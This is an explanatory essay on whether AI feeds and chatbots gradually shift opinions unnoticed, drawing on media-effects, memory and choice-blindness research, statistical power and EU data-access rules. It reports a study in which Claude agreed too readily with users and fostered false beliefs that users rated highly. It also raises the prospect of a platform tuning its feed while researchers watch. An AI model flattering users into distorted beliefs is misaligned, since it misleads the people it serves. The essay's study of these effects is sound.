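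In a further experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people chose a white man as the likeliest financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change significantly. Such pictures can also spread to people who never use the generator, and could end up in the training data for later generators.

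Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that none of these experiments tested whether the bias lasted. They also found that people became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm. Feedback can therefore improve people's judgement or worsen it, depending on what the system has learned.

### Twenty years of Fox News

Partisan television has existed long enough to provide evidence about years of exposure. Fox News began in 1996, and cable companies added it in some American towns earlier than in others. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan compared these towns and found that Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections where Fox was available. They couldn't tell whether the effect would last or would fade as viewers learned to allow for the channel's slant.

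*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a convenient position in the cable line-up. Where Fox's position led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share among those viewers rose by 0.3 points. This looks large for about two hours of television a year, but 2.5 minutes is an average, and some people may have watched far more while others watched none. Extending the figure in proportion would also be absurd, since five extra hours a week would then raise the Republican share by 36 points.

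Martin and Yurukoglu also modelled a self-reinforcing process in which people choose news that suits their views, the news changes those views, and the changed views affect what they choose next. Much of the evidence that this happens in individuals, however, depends on the model's assumptions.

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, studied Fox News's effects from 2000 to 2020 and found that it had moved Americans' ideology and party identification to the right. This is the best evidence that years of influence can change party identification, which shorter experiments leave unchanged. X's algorithm didn't change which party people supported within seven weeks, and the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift.

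However, a lasting effect of Fox doesn't prove that its influence kept adding up. Fox never stopped broadcasting, so a shift that had reached a plateau would also have lasted. The channel's audience and content changed over the two decades too, which could make its influence grow even if nothing accumulated within any one viewer. Long-run studies of television support the claim that continuous influence can have lasting consequences, but they can't show how far the same person's views would keep shifting.

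### Why influences might not accumulate

Many things influence people at once. Ines reads posts against bus lanes, but she also rides the bus, talks to neighbours and sees an advertisement from the council. Rival campaigns that use AI may also cancel each other out, which could help explain the lack of real-world persuasion that Tadepalli points to.

People also choose their sources. The Fox viewers stopped watching CNN once nobody paid them to. Choosing sources protects people from influences they dislike, but it can prolong the ones they enjoy. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their audiences don't want to watch alternatives.

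*No Polarization From Partisan News* (Wojcieszak, de Leeuw and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence against accumulation. The study combined surveys with twelve months of browsing records from two groups, of 303 and 904 people, and found no sign that reading partisan news made people more polarized. Because people chose their own news, the study can't isolate cause and effect as an experiment would. But if a year of partisan news usually had large effects, the study should have found some trace of them.

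In the Meta experiments during the 2020 election, researchers moved some users to a chronological feed for three months and detected no change in their views. Suppose years of ranked feeds had shifted those views until the effect levelled off, and the shift faded by 10% a week without the ranking. Three months on the chronological feed would then have removed about three quarters of it. The original shift was therefore probably small, or it was of a kind that doesn't fade when the ranking stops, perhaps because it was permanent or because the accounts people already followed sustained it.

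A defender of the premise can reply that a single system pushing everyone in one direction differs from scattered influences. Suppose each of 52 weekly pushes moves a person by 0.125 points and nothing fades. If the direction is random each week, the person typically ends up about 0.9 points from where they started. If it is always the same, they end up 6.5 points away. Random pushes also average out to almost nothing across a million people, whereas a common push does not.

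This reply works best when many people are pushed in the same direction, as when an owner tilts a feed towards one party or millions of people use a chatbot that favours the same answer. It works less well for a feed that gives each person more of what they already like. Such a feed might push Ines against bus lanes and her neighbour in favour of them. That could drive the two apart, but it wouldn't move public opinion as a whole. A common push also has to be strong enough to have an effect despite everything else people see, including systems that push the other way.

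### When a small average matters

A small shift in votes can decide a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for towns with Fox News implied a shift of only 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points nationwide in 2000, because the channel reached only about 35% of households. That was still around 200,000 votes, and George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes. The same shift would not change the winner of an election decided by ten points.

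A small average effect can also come from large changes in a few people. An average shift of 1 point on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved by 1 point, or that two people in a hundred moved by 50. The Fox result was closer to the second case. The economists estimated that the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, a big change for those viewers that barely showed in the national vote.

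Self-reinforcement seems most plausible among a small group of this kind. Dohnány and colleagues argue that long conversations with a chatbot can create a loop in vulnerable users. The chatbot's tendencies interact with the person's biases, which strengthens harmful beliefs, deepens the person's attachment to the chatbot and leaves them more isolated. They think this could help bring on or prolong psychiatric illness in extreme cases. The paper proposes a mechanism and doesn't measure how often it occurs. If it affected one user in a thousand, it would barely change the average in an experiment on 3,000 people, but a chatbot with a billion users would have a million such cases.

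## Why the person affected may not notice

The argument's fourth premise is that people don't notice a shift that grows for years, which makes it harder to resist. To notice that an opinion has changed, people have to compare it with what they used to think. Few write their opinions down, so they usually have to rely on memory.

### Misremembering where you started

In 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students whether schools should bus children to other neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed the question in small groups with others who shared their view and one person, secretly working for the researchers, who argued hard for the other side. Students tended to move towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original answers, they remembered answers closer to their new opinions than to their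 old ones (experiment described in Wolfe and Williams, 2018, *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*).

The political scientist Gregory Markus found the same pattern over a much longer period. In 1982, Americans tried to recall political opinions they had given in a 1973 survey. On most questions, their recollections were closer to their 1982 opinions than to their 1973 answers.

Wolfe and Williams ran two experiments, with 128 and 117 students who had strong views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Between 6 and 11 weeks after stating their view, the students read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. They then gave their current view and tried to recall their first answer. In the table, 1 is the strongest form of the student's original view and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite view.

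| Experiment and text | First answer | Answer after reading | First answer as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text against their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, text supporting their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text against their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, text supporting their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read the opposing text moved by 1.79 points on average, but their recollections implied a move of only 0.44 points, missing about three quarters of the change. The second experiment gave almost the same result. Part of the error may come from choosing participants who had given strong answers, since some of them would have given milder ones on another day whatever they read. The error among students who read a supporting text gives a rough estimate of this effect. It was about 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 among those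 who read the opposing text.

Understanding the text better didn't help students recall their first answers. However, the researchers chose spanking as the topic partly because few students had children, so most were unlikely to be very committed to a view. People may better remember their past position on a cause they have campaigned for.

One explanation, which the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989, is that people work out their past opinions instead of remembering them. They start from their current opinion and adjust for how much they believe such opinions usually change. Someone who assumes their views are stable will therefore miss a real change. People can also report changes that didn't happen. Wolfe and Williams cite studies in which people read arguments on both sides of an issue and said their views had become more extreme, although their answers before and after reading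 tended not to show it.

Suppose Ines rated bus lanes at 70 out of 100 two years ago and rates them at 40 today. If she remembers only a quarter of the change, as the students did, she will think she started at about 48. She may tell a friend that she was never very keen on them.

### Giving reasons for an opinion

Ines may also be sure that her opinion is her own because she can explain it. Experiments on "choice blindness" suggest that people can explain choices they never made. In the first, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to swap in the other one.

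When experimenters swapped the face people had chosen for the one they had rejected, people failed to detect 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* adds that the reasons people gave for choosing the swapped faces were about as certain, specific and emotional as their reasons for real choices.

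In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would notice changes to their own answers about politics. At a Swedish university, 140 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements on health care, education and the environment. A researcher then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 51.6% of the altered ones.

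The participants answered the same questions again a few minutes later and a week later. Where they had accepted an altered answer, 73% of their new answers were on the opposite side from their original one after a few minutes, and 41% were after a week. Where the software hadn't altered the answer or the participant had corrected it, 10% to 12% were on the opposite side.

These percentages may overstate the effect, because people who were less sure of an answer were more likely to accept an altered version of it. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, corrected or not, since the software chose at random which ones to alter. By that measure, an alteration moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes and about 5 points after a week, which is still a lot for one false record of a person's own view. The same team replicated the results with 232 people.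 Participants who did better on a short reasoning test corrected more of the altered answers, but those more involved in politics didn't.

The main challenge to this research is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 rounds. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, the total reported rose to 92.1%. Ten participants reported nothing during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of the 8 swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for them. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they didn't report at the time,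 which suggests surprise.

This is good evidence that earlier experiments overstated how blind people are to their choices, but the effect does not disappear entirely. In a second experiment with 23 people and photographs of faces, participants never reported 26.1% of the swaps, and many of their later identifications were wrong.

Participants who noticed an alteration but said nothing would also have had little reason to adopt an answer they knew wasn't theirs, so silent detection poorly explains why opinions were still different a week later. They might have persuaded themselves by arguing for the answer, and among accepted alterations the initial shift was about 10 points larger when participants had to give reasons. But opinions also shifted among people who only had to confirm the altered answer.

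### Working out what caused a change

Even someone who knows that their opinion has changed may be wrong about why. A 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson is the best-known statement of this view. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it.

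Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When people explain a judgment, they mostly offer a plausible theory of what caused it, much as an outsider would, and that theory may happen to be right.

Critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the claim was hard to disprove, because Nisbett and Wilson could dismiss any accurate explanation as a lucky guess. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are thinking about at the time, but do worse when they have to reconstruct it later. The stockings are also a weaker example than they seem, because shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the last, as Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014. Position would then have affected the order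 of comparison without being anyone's reason for choosing, so the shoppers would have been less mistaken in denying its influence.

The narrower claim is enough to explain why people may not notice slow influence. If Ines explains an opinion she formed over two years of scrolling, she is reconstructing its causes long afterwards, when her account is least reliable. She will probably cite the arguments she finds convincing. These may be her real reasons, but they don't explain why she saw those arguments so often and the opposing ones so rarely. Similarly, most of the experts who analysed data with an AI agent repeated its points, but few mentioned the agent.

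### Gradual changes and missing posts

People often illustrate slow influence with the biologically false story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water until it boils. A healthy frog tries to get out when the water becomes uncomfortable. In a nineteenth-century experiment by Friedrich Goltz, the frogs that stayed were ones whose brains he had removed.

Research on human vision provides better evidence. In 2000, Daniel Simons and colleagues reported experiments in which they altered photographs over 12 seconds, for example by slowly fading an object out or changing its colour. People missed these changes about as often as, or more often than, changes hidden behind a brief blank screen. Gradual changes lack the flicker that draws the eye and makes sudden changes of the same size easy to see.

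This finding applies only partly to opinions. An opinion has no position in the visual field, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism is involved. In both cases, though, the person has trouble making the comparison that would reveal the change. Suppose a feed moves Ines's view of bus lanes by 0.125 points a week, none of it fades, and her mood moves it up or down by 5 points from day to day. She can't detect the trend by comparing this week with last week. After a year, the shift is 6.5 points, enough to stand out a little if she compares averages over several weeks. But she would need to remember what she thought a year ago, and her memory has probably shifted along with her opinion.

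The visual research applies more directly to a feed's contents. Posts about bus lanes could go from one in fifty posts to one in ten over several months without any single day looking unusual. People can miss abrupt changes too. In the reranking experiment on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience.

Posts that a feed leaves out are harder still to notice. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed 40 Facebook users the posts that the site had withheld from their feeds. More than half hadn't known that Facebook filtered posts. Some had wrongly assumed that friends whose posts never appeared were deliberately excluding them. Far more people probably know about ranking today. But even if Ines knows that her feed leaves posts out, she doesn't know which ones it left out this morning, just as she can know that a chatbot selects hotels without knowing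 about the cheaper fifth one.

### Conversations that users rated highly

The largest study of how this happens with a chatbot is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their own value judgments, or leading them to act against their values. A chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is an example of severe potential for false beliefs.

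Severe potential was rare. Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any type occurred in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and fewer than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because a user who never realises something went wrong won't return to say so. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of the users still held these beliefs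 and expressed no regret.

To see how users rated such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own.

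That contrast may partly reflect how the researchers identified the cases. They found distorted actions and values largely through expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. It shows that a company can't detect this type of harm from users' ratings, because people who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain. Training a chatbot on such ratings alone might reward behaviour that leads to false beliefs. Anthropic's own scoring model, which it uses in training, did somewhat better. When the researchers used it to pick the best of several answers to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such replies became neither much more nor much less common.

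The study provides only indirect evidence about slow influence, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over months. Another language model judged which beliefs were distorted, though its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time. Users actively asked Claude what to do or whether they were right, and false beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing too readily with something the user had suggested. Anthropic describes this as people giving up their own judgment voluntarily. That differs from a system steering people towards its owner's goals, but someone who asks for an opinion may still not notice how much it changes them.

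### When people do notice

People who use feeds often complain that a platform hides their posts, favours one party or exploits anger, but their suspicions can be wrong. Some participants in the X experiment described changes that the researchers hadn't made, and in the bookselling experiment some people who used the ordinary search page reported a bias but couldn't say which books it favoured. If people complain whether or not a feed is slanted, their complaints don't show when it is.

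People also notice some influence and welcome it. Omar knows that his music service introduced him to West African guitar music. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and concluded, in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, that how people use chatbots depends on whether they feel more capable as a result. That is a reason not to treat every change in a chatbot user as damage. But feeling more capable is the user's own impression, and the high ratings in Anthropic's data show that such impressions can be wrong.

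Noticing an influence doesn't always protect people, either. The chatbot that promoted a worse index fund was just as persuasive when people knew that the bank owned it and stood to gain. Awareness can also come too late. Some Claude users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted them at once, one saying "it wasn't me", but by then the other person had read them. People who know about an influence may also accept it. When Eslami and colleagues contacted the Facebook users in their study again months later, the users were about as satisfied with the site as they had been before learning about the filtering, and many used it more actively.

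### A device that holds a person's past opinions

If people's memory of their past opinions shifts along with their opinions, a written record may be the only reliable evidence of change. Wolfe and Williams could detect their students' memory errors only because they had kept the students' first answers. An assistant with memory, or a device that transcribes conversations, could keep a similar record for millions of people.

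Suppose Ines told her assistant two years ago that bus lanes were worth the trouble, and last month that they were a waste of road. The assistant could store both remarks with their dates, or it could keep one up-to-date line saying that she opposes bus lanes, which would be sensible if its purpose is to give her relevant answers. If she asks what she has usually thought about bus lanes, the first design can show her that she changed her mind. The second can only repeat her current opinion, so she loses the evidence of the change even though nobody has falsified anything.

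Deliberate tampering could do more. In the Swedish experiment, the closest test so far of showing people a false record of their own opinions, participants accepted about half of the altered answers within minutes of giving the real ones. Two years later, Ines would remember her original opinion much less well, which would make a false entry harder to challenge. She might also trust her own assistant more than a stranger's tablet. But she would be reading the entry alone, with no researcher waiting for an explanation, so she might feel freer to reject it. No experiment seems to have tested false records of opinions that old.

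An accurate record helps only if Ines looks at it, and she has no reason to check if she believes she has always disliked bus lanes. If she comes across her old remark, she may decide that she was joking or hadn't thought about it properly. She may be right, since some early opinions are little more than guesses. Even so, she would be considering what she said rather than a memory that her present opinion has altered.

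## Why researchers may fail to measure it

The argument's fifth premise is that researchers don't detect these shifts in opinion, though by comparing thousands of people they might find one even if Ines can't tell that her own opinion of bus lanes has moved. To detect a small shift, they need a great many people and an unaffected group to compare them with.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If they compare two groups of n people each, the difference between the group averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. The true effect, d, has to be about 2.8 times that large, which is the sum of the 1.96 needed to reach the usual threshold for significance and the 0.84 needed to reach it 80% of the time.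 Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 15.7/d², hence the rule of thumb that each group needs 16/d² people.

A study needs about 1,100 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 SD, the size of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. To detect an effect of 0.03 SD, roughly what Stray and colleagues found for polarization, it needs about 17,800 per group.

Surveying participants before the experiment reduces the number needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the study needs 1 − r² times as many participants as it would without the first survey, which is 36% as many when r is 0.8. Dropout increases the number researchers have to recruit.

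| Effect | No earlier survey | With an earlier survey | With an earlier survey, if 60% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,800 | 6,400 | 16,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 | 57,600 | 144,000 |

A 60% loss is realistic, since Stray and colleagues had lost about that share of their participants by the January survey. A study lasting several years would probably lose more, and people's first answers would predict their later ones less well. If the correlation between first and later answers fell to 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 33,000 recruits per group, even at 60% dropout.

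Dropout can also create a false result. Suppose a new feed has no effect on anger but annoys the angriest users, so an extra 5% of its group leave the study. If those people were 0.6 SD angrier than average, the remaining group would look about 0.03 SD calmer on average, and recruiting more people wouldn't fix this.

A study that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate its size. With 1,600 people per group, researchers have about a 14% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.03 SD. Their estimate has to reach 0.07 SD to count as significant, so if they do detect the effect, they will report it as more than twice its real size.

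Advertisers have struggled to measure their influence for years, even with far more data than most academics have. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, because individual spending varies so much that its standard deviation is often ten times the average.

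Suppose a retailer's customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100. An ad campaign costs 25 cents a person and the retailer keeps half of every sale, so the campaign breaks even if it raises spending by 50 cents a person. That is 0.005 SD, and detecting it takes 640,000 people per group. Distinguishing a 10% return from a zero return means detecting a difference of 5 cents, which takes 64 million people per group. Lewis and Rao estimate that an informative experiment requires more than 10 million person-weeks in many cases.

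Opinions vary much less than spending, so political researchers have an easier task. But the advertising results show that companies can pay for influence for years without knowing how much they are getting. An owner who wanted to shift users' tastes slightly might not be able to confirm that it had worked either.

### Control groups that were exposed years ago

An experiment estimates what happens when some people's exposure changes, given everything that happened to them before. If researchers paid half of a group of lifelong smokers to stop for three months and then compared cancer rates, the two halves would hardly differ. That would not show that smoking is safe, because both halves had already smoked for most of their lives.

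The Meta experiment on chronological feeds had a similar weakness, because turning the ranking off after years of use reveals only the part of its effect that disappears quickly. Increasing exposure doesn't solve the problem, because it adds nothing if people's opinions have already levelled off. In either case, researchers may find no effect even when the total effect since people joined is large.

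People who have never used the system would make a better control group, but they are scarce, and those who have avoided social media for fifteen years probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) covers a study from the collaboration with Meta on the 2020 election. Researchers stopped showing some users posts by sources that repeatedly shared falsehoods. This didn't measurably change what those users believed, but it couldn't undo the effects of what they had read in earlier years. Most users also rarely saw such posts in the first place, so an average could hide an effect on the few who saw many. If one person in twenty saw many of them and removing them changed that person's beliefs by 0.2 SD, the average change would be 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take 160,000 people per group.

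### Influence that spreads

People in the two groups may also talk to each other. Suppose a feed moves its users by 0.10 SD, and they pass on 30% of that shift to friends in the control group. Researchers will measure a difference of only 0.07 SD, and they will need twice as many people to detect it.

One remedy is to assign whole towns to each version of the feed. But people in the same town tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less information. The number of participants needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of participants per town and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 participants per town and a ρ of just 0.02, the factor is about 3. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would then take 53,000 people per group, spread over 530 towns.

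Experiments on individuals also miss any effect a feed has by changing what people post. If X started to favour long, calm posts for everyone, campaigners would presumably learn to write them. But when researchers change the feeds of only a thousand volunteers, nobody else has a reason to write differently.

### Asking about the wrong thing

Researchers choose their survey questions before they know what a feed will change. Hardly any survey would have asked Ines about bus lanes.

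If researchers ask about everything, each extra question adds another chance of a false positive. With 100 questions, the simplest correction is to use a significance threshold of 0.05% for each, which raises the 16 in the rule of thumb to about 37. Researchers would then need more than twice as many people, and more participants would give up because of the survey's length.

Researchers have concentrated on politics partly because good questions about it already exist and partly because people worry about elections. Their focus is therefore weak evidence of where slow influence is likely to be largest.

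### Effects that cancel out

A personalised feed can push people in different directions. Suppose it moves half of its users by +0.2 SD on some question and the other half by −0.2 SD. Everyone has changed, but the average effect is zero, so an experiment that compares averages won't detect the change, however many people take part.

The answers will be slightly more spread out, though. If the direction of the push is unrelated to what people thought before, the variance rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2² = 1.04, and the standard deviation rises by about 2%. The table shows how many people researchers would need to study to detect the change by different methods, assuming the answers follow a bell curve.

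| What researchers compare | People per group |
|---|---|
| Averages, if everyone had moved by +0.2 SD | 400 |
| Averages, with half moving each way | No number is enough |
| How spread out the answers are | About 20,000 |
| How much each person's answer changed since an earlier survey | About 3,500 |
| Averages within each half, if researchers know who is in which | 800 |

The number in the third row from the bottom is so large because a 2% difference in spread is easy to confuse with chance. Surveying the same people earlier helps because each person's answers change much less over time than answers differ between people, so any added influence is easier to detect.

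It helps researchers most to know which way the feed pushed each person. If the feed pushes people further towards the side they already favour, researchers can sort participants by their earlier answers. The spread of answers would also grow by about 17%, which a study with a few hundred people per group could detect. The effect is harder to measure when its direction depends on something the platform logged but researchers never recorded, such as which of two posts about bus lanes a person happened to click first.

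### What the company knows

According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), outside researchers on closed platforms can't change how the platform works, can't see what each user saw or did, and don't know how the company's systems produced the result. Companies usually don't disclose the tests they run on their users, though they have occasionally worked with academics they selected.

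Researchers' access to data has also worsened. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*.

Even a study done in close collaboration with a platform can leave out important changes to the platform's algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), one of the Meta experiments, compared Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. It reported that content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. But during those months Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, some meant to limit false claims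 of voter fraud after the election. The control group's feed therefore changed partway through the experiment, and the paper didn't report this.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this mattered in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, using a separate dataset of news links that Meta had shared with researchers. The share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after election day and recovered the following March. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

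A rough calculation suggests that if the changes caused the whole drop and applied only from election day, they lowered the ranked feed's average share by about 13% over the experiment. Without them, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 32% instead of 41%. If the changes had affected the entire period equally, the gap without them would have been about 22%. These figures are uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop.

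Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues think this caveat is not enough when the system changed during the experiment itself. They have a point, since readers would have assumed that the control group had Facebook's ordinary feed. But their criticism mainly concerns what people saw. If the emergency changes widened the gap between the feeds, the researchers found no change in political attitudes even with the wider gap. The experiment can't show how the ranking that people used in an ordinary month would have compared.

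Academics now often register their plans before an experiment so that they can't quietly change them later, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows researchers are studying its feed could improve it until they leave. They don't accuse Meta of doing this in 2020, when it had an obvious other reason to change its feed.

### Experiments without permission

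Researchers can avoid depending on the platform by altering feeds in the user's own browser, as Piccardi and colleagues did. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) present this as a possible answer to platforms' reluctance to collaborate. They also point out that a platform can change its algorithm later, making the findings out of date, which a browser extension can't prevent.

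An extension also doesn't control what the platform sends. Participants have to keep it installed, which few people would do for five years.

Open platforms give researchers more control. Bluesky separates the storage of posts from the software that ranks, moderates and displays them, so outsiders can replace one part while people keep using the real network. Brady and colleagues did this. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that such experiments combine real behaviour with a degree of control that otherwise requires a laboratory or a partnership with a company.

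The result is still specific to the feed that the researchers built. Brady and colleagues' engagement feed had far less data on each user than large platforms hold, and Bluesky's users had chosen to join an unusual network. An experiment there can show that a type of ranking can change people, but it can't measure what X or TikTok did to their own users last year.

### Europe's right to data

To measure gradual influence, researchers need the companies' records. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to minors' mental health. The companies themselves decide on applications for public data, such as posts and likes, while access to internal data requires approval from a national regulator. A study of gradual influence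 would most need records of what each user was shown and the results of tests on algorithms, which Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* classes as internal data.

The second route opened in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained data. Regulators had still approved none in mid-September, according to notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026).

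One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, as it recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator, which oversees TikTok and most of the other large services, replied that the application had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the applicants hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers or shown enough independence from commercial interests. Some of them had already taken part in a pilot of the process. Even after approval, the platform can ask to amend the demand for data, and mediation or a legal challenge can follow, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

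Applicants also have to ask for data without knowing exactly what exists. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial so far. Researchers who want to study several platforms have to submit a separate application for each.

The route for public data works better at some companies than at others. According to Bruns, TikTok approved about three quarters of applications, while X rejected about three quarters. The European Commission calculated an even lower acceptance rate for X, 4.7%, and in December 2025 fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give public data to Democracy Reporting International, which wanted to study the Hungarian election campaign (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).

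X has since promised free access and faster decisions, and the Commission accepted its plan in July. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, and that the board of national regulators thought it was insufficient. Samuel (2026) argues in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last* that the only way to test the promise is to apply for access.

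ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A start-up selling recording pendants would have far fewer than the 45 million users required for designation.

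Even researchers whose applications succeed get data that the company has compiled. Victor Alamercery, who works on the law at the Commission, acknowledged at an event in Paris in November that researchers will have to check this data against other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents. The law also doesn't let researchers change anyone's feed, so they will often still have to compare people who chose different things. They could avoid this if they managed to obtain the results of a company's own randomised tests.

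### Can anything count against the argument?

A sceptic could object that every null result so far has met with an excuse: the sample was too small, the control group had already changed, or the survey used the wrong question. If the claim is that AI systems change people in ways nobody can detect, no evidence could refute it, and there is no good reason to believe it.

The sceptic is right about that version of the claim. It becomes testable only when someone states how large the effect is, on what outcome, in which people and over what period. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that X's algorithm moves new users' policy opinions at least 0.1 standard deviations to the right within a year.

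Null results count against claims of this kind because they set upper limits on the effect. Velez and colleagues' experiment on covert political argument is consistent with an effect of up to about 0.12 standard deviations in eight weeks, if its three groups were of equal size. That rules out a shift of half a standard deviation over the same period. The limit applies to that chatbot, period and kind of policy, and may not hold for ten years of use.

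A null result should change people's minds less when the study was less likely to detect the effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a feed shifts opinions by 0.1 SD and a 50% chance that it does nothing. A study with 1,600 people per group then finds no significant difference. A study of this size would miss a 0.1 SD effect about 19% of the time, and would find no significant difference 95% of the time if the feed did nothing. The result therefore lowers the chance that the effect exists from 50% to 17%. If the suspected effect were 0.03 SD, the same study would miss it 86% of the time, and the chance would fall only to 48%.

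So someone who believes in tiny effects can reasonably discount most of the null results. But they shouldn't give much weight to most positive results from studies of that size either, because a study that rarely detects the effect produces many of its positive findings by luck. A belief that has survived only because nobody has tested it remains at its starting probability of 48%.

### When a large effect can stay hidden

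An influence that keeps growing should become easier to detect. If a feed's effect grows by 0.03 SD every three months and none of it fades, researchers need 17,800 people per group to detect it after three months, 1,100 after a year and about 45 after five years.

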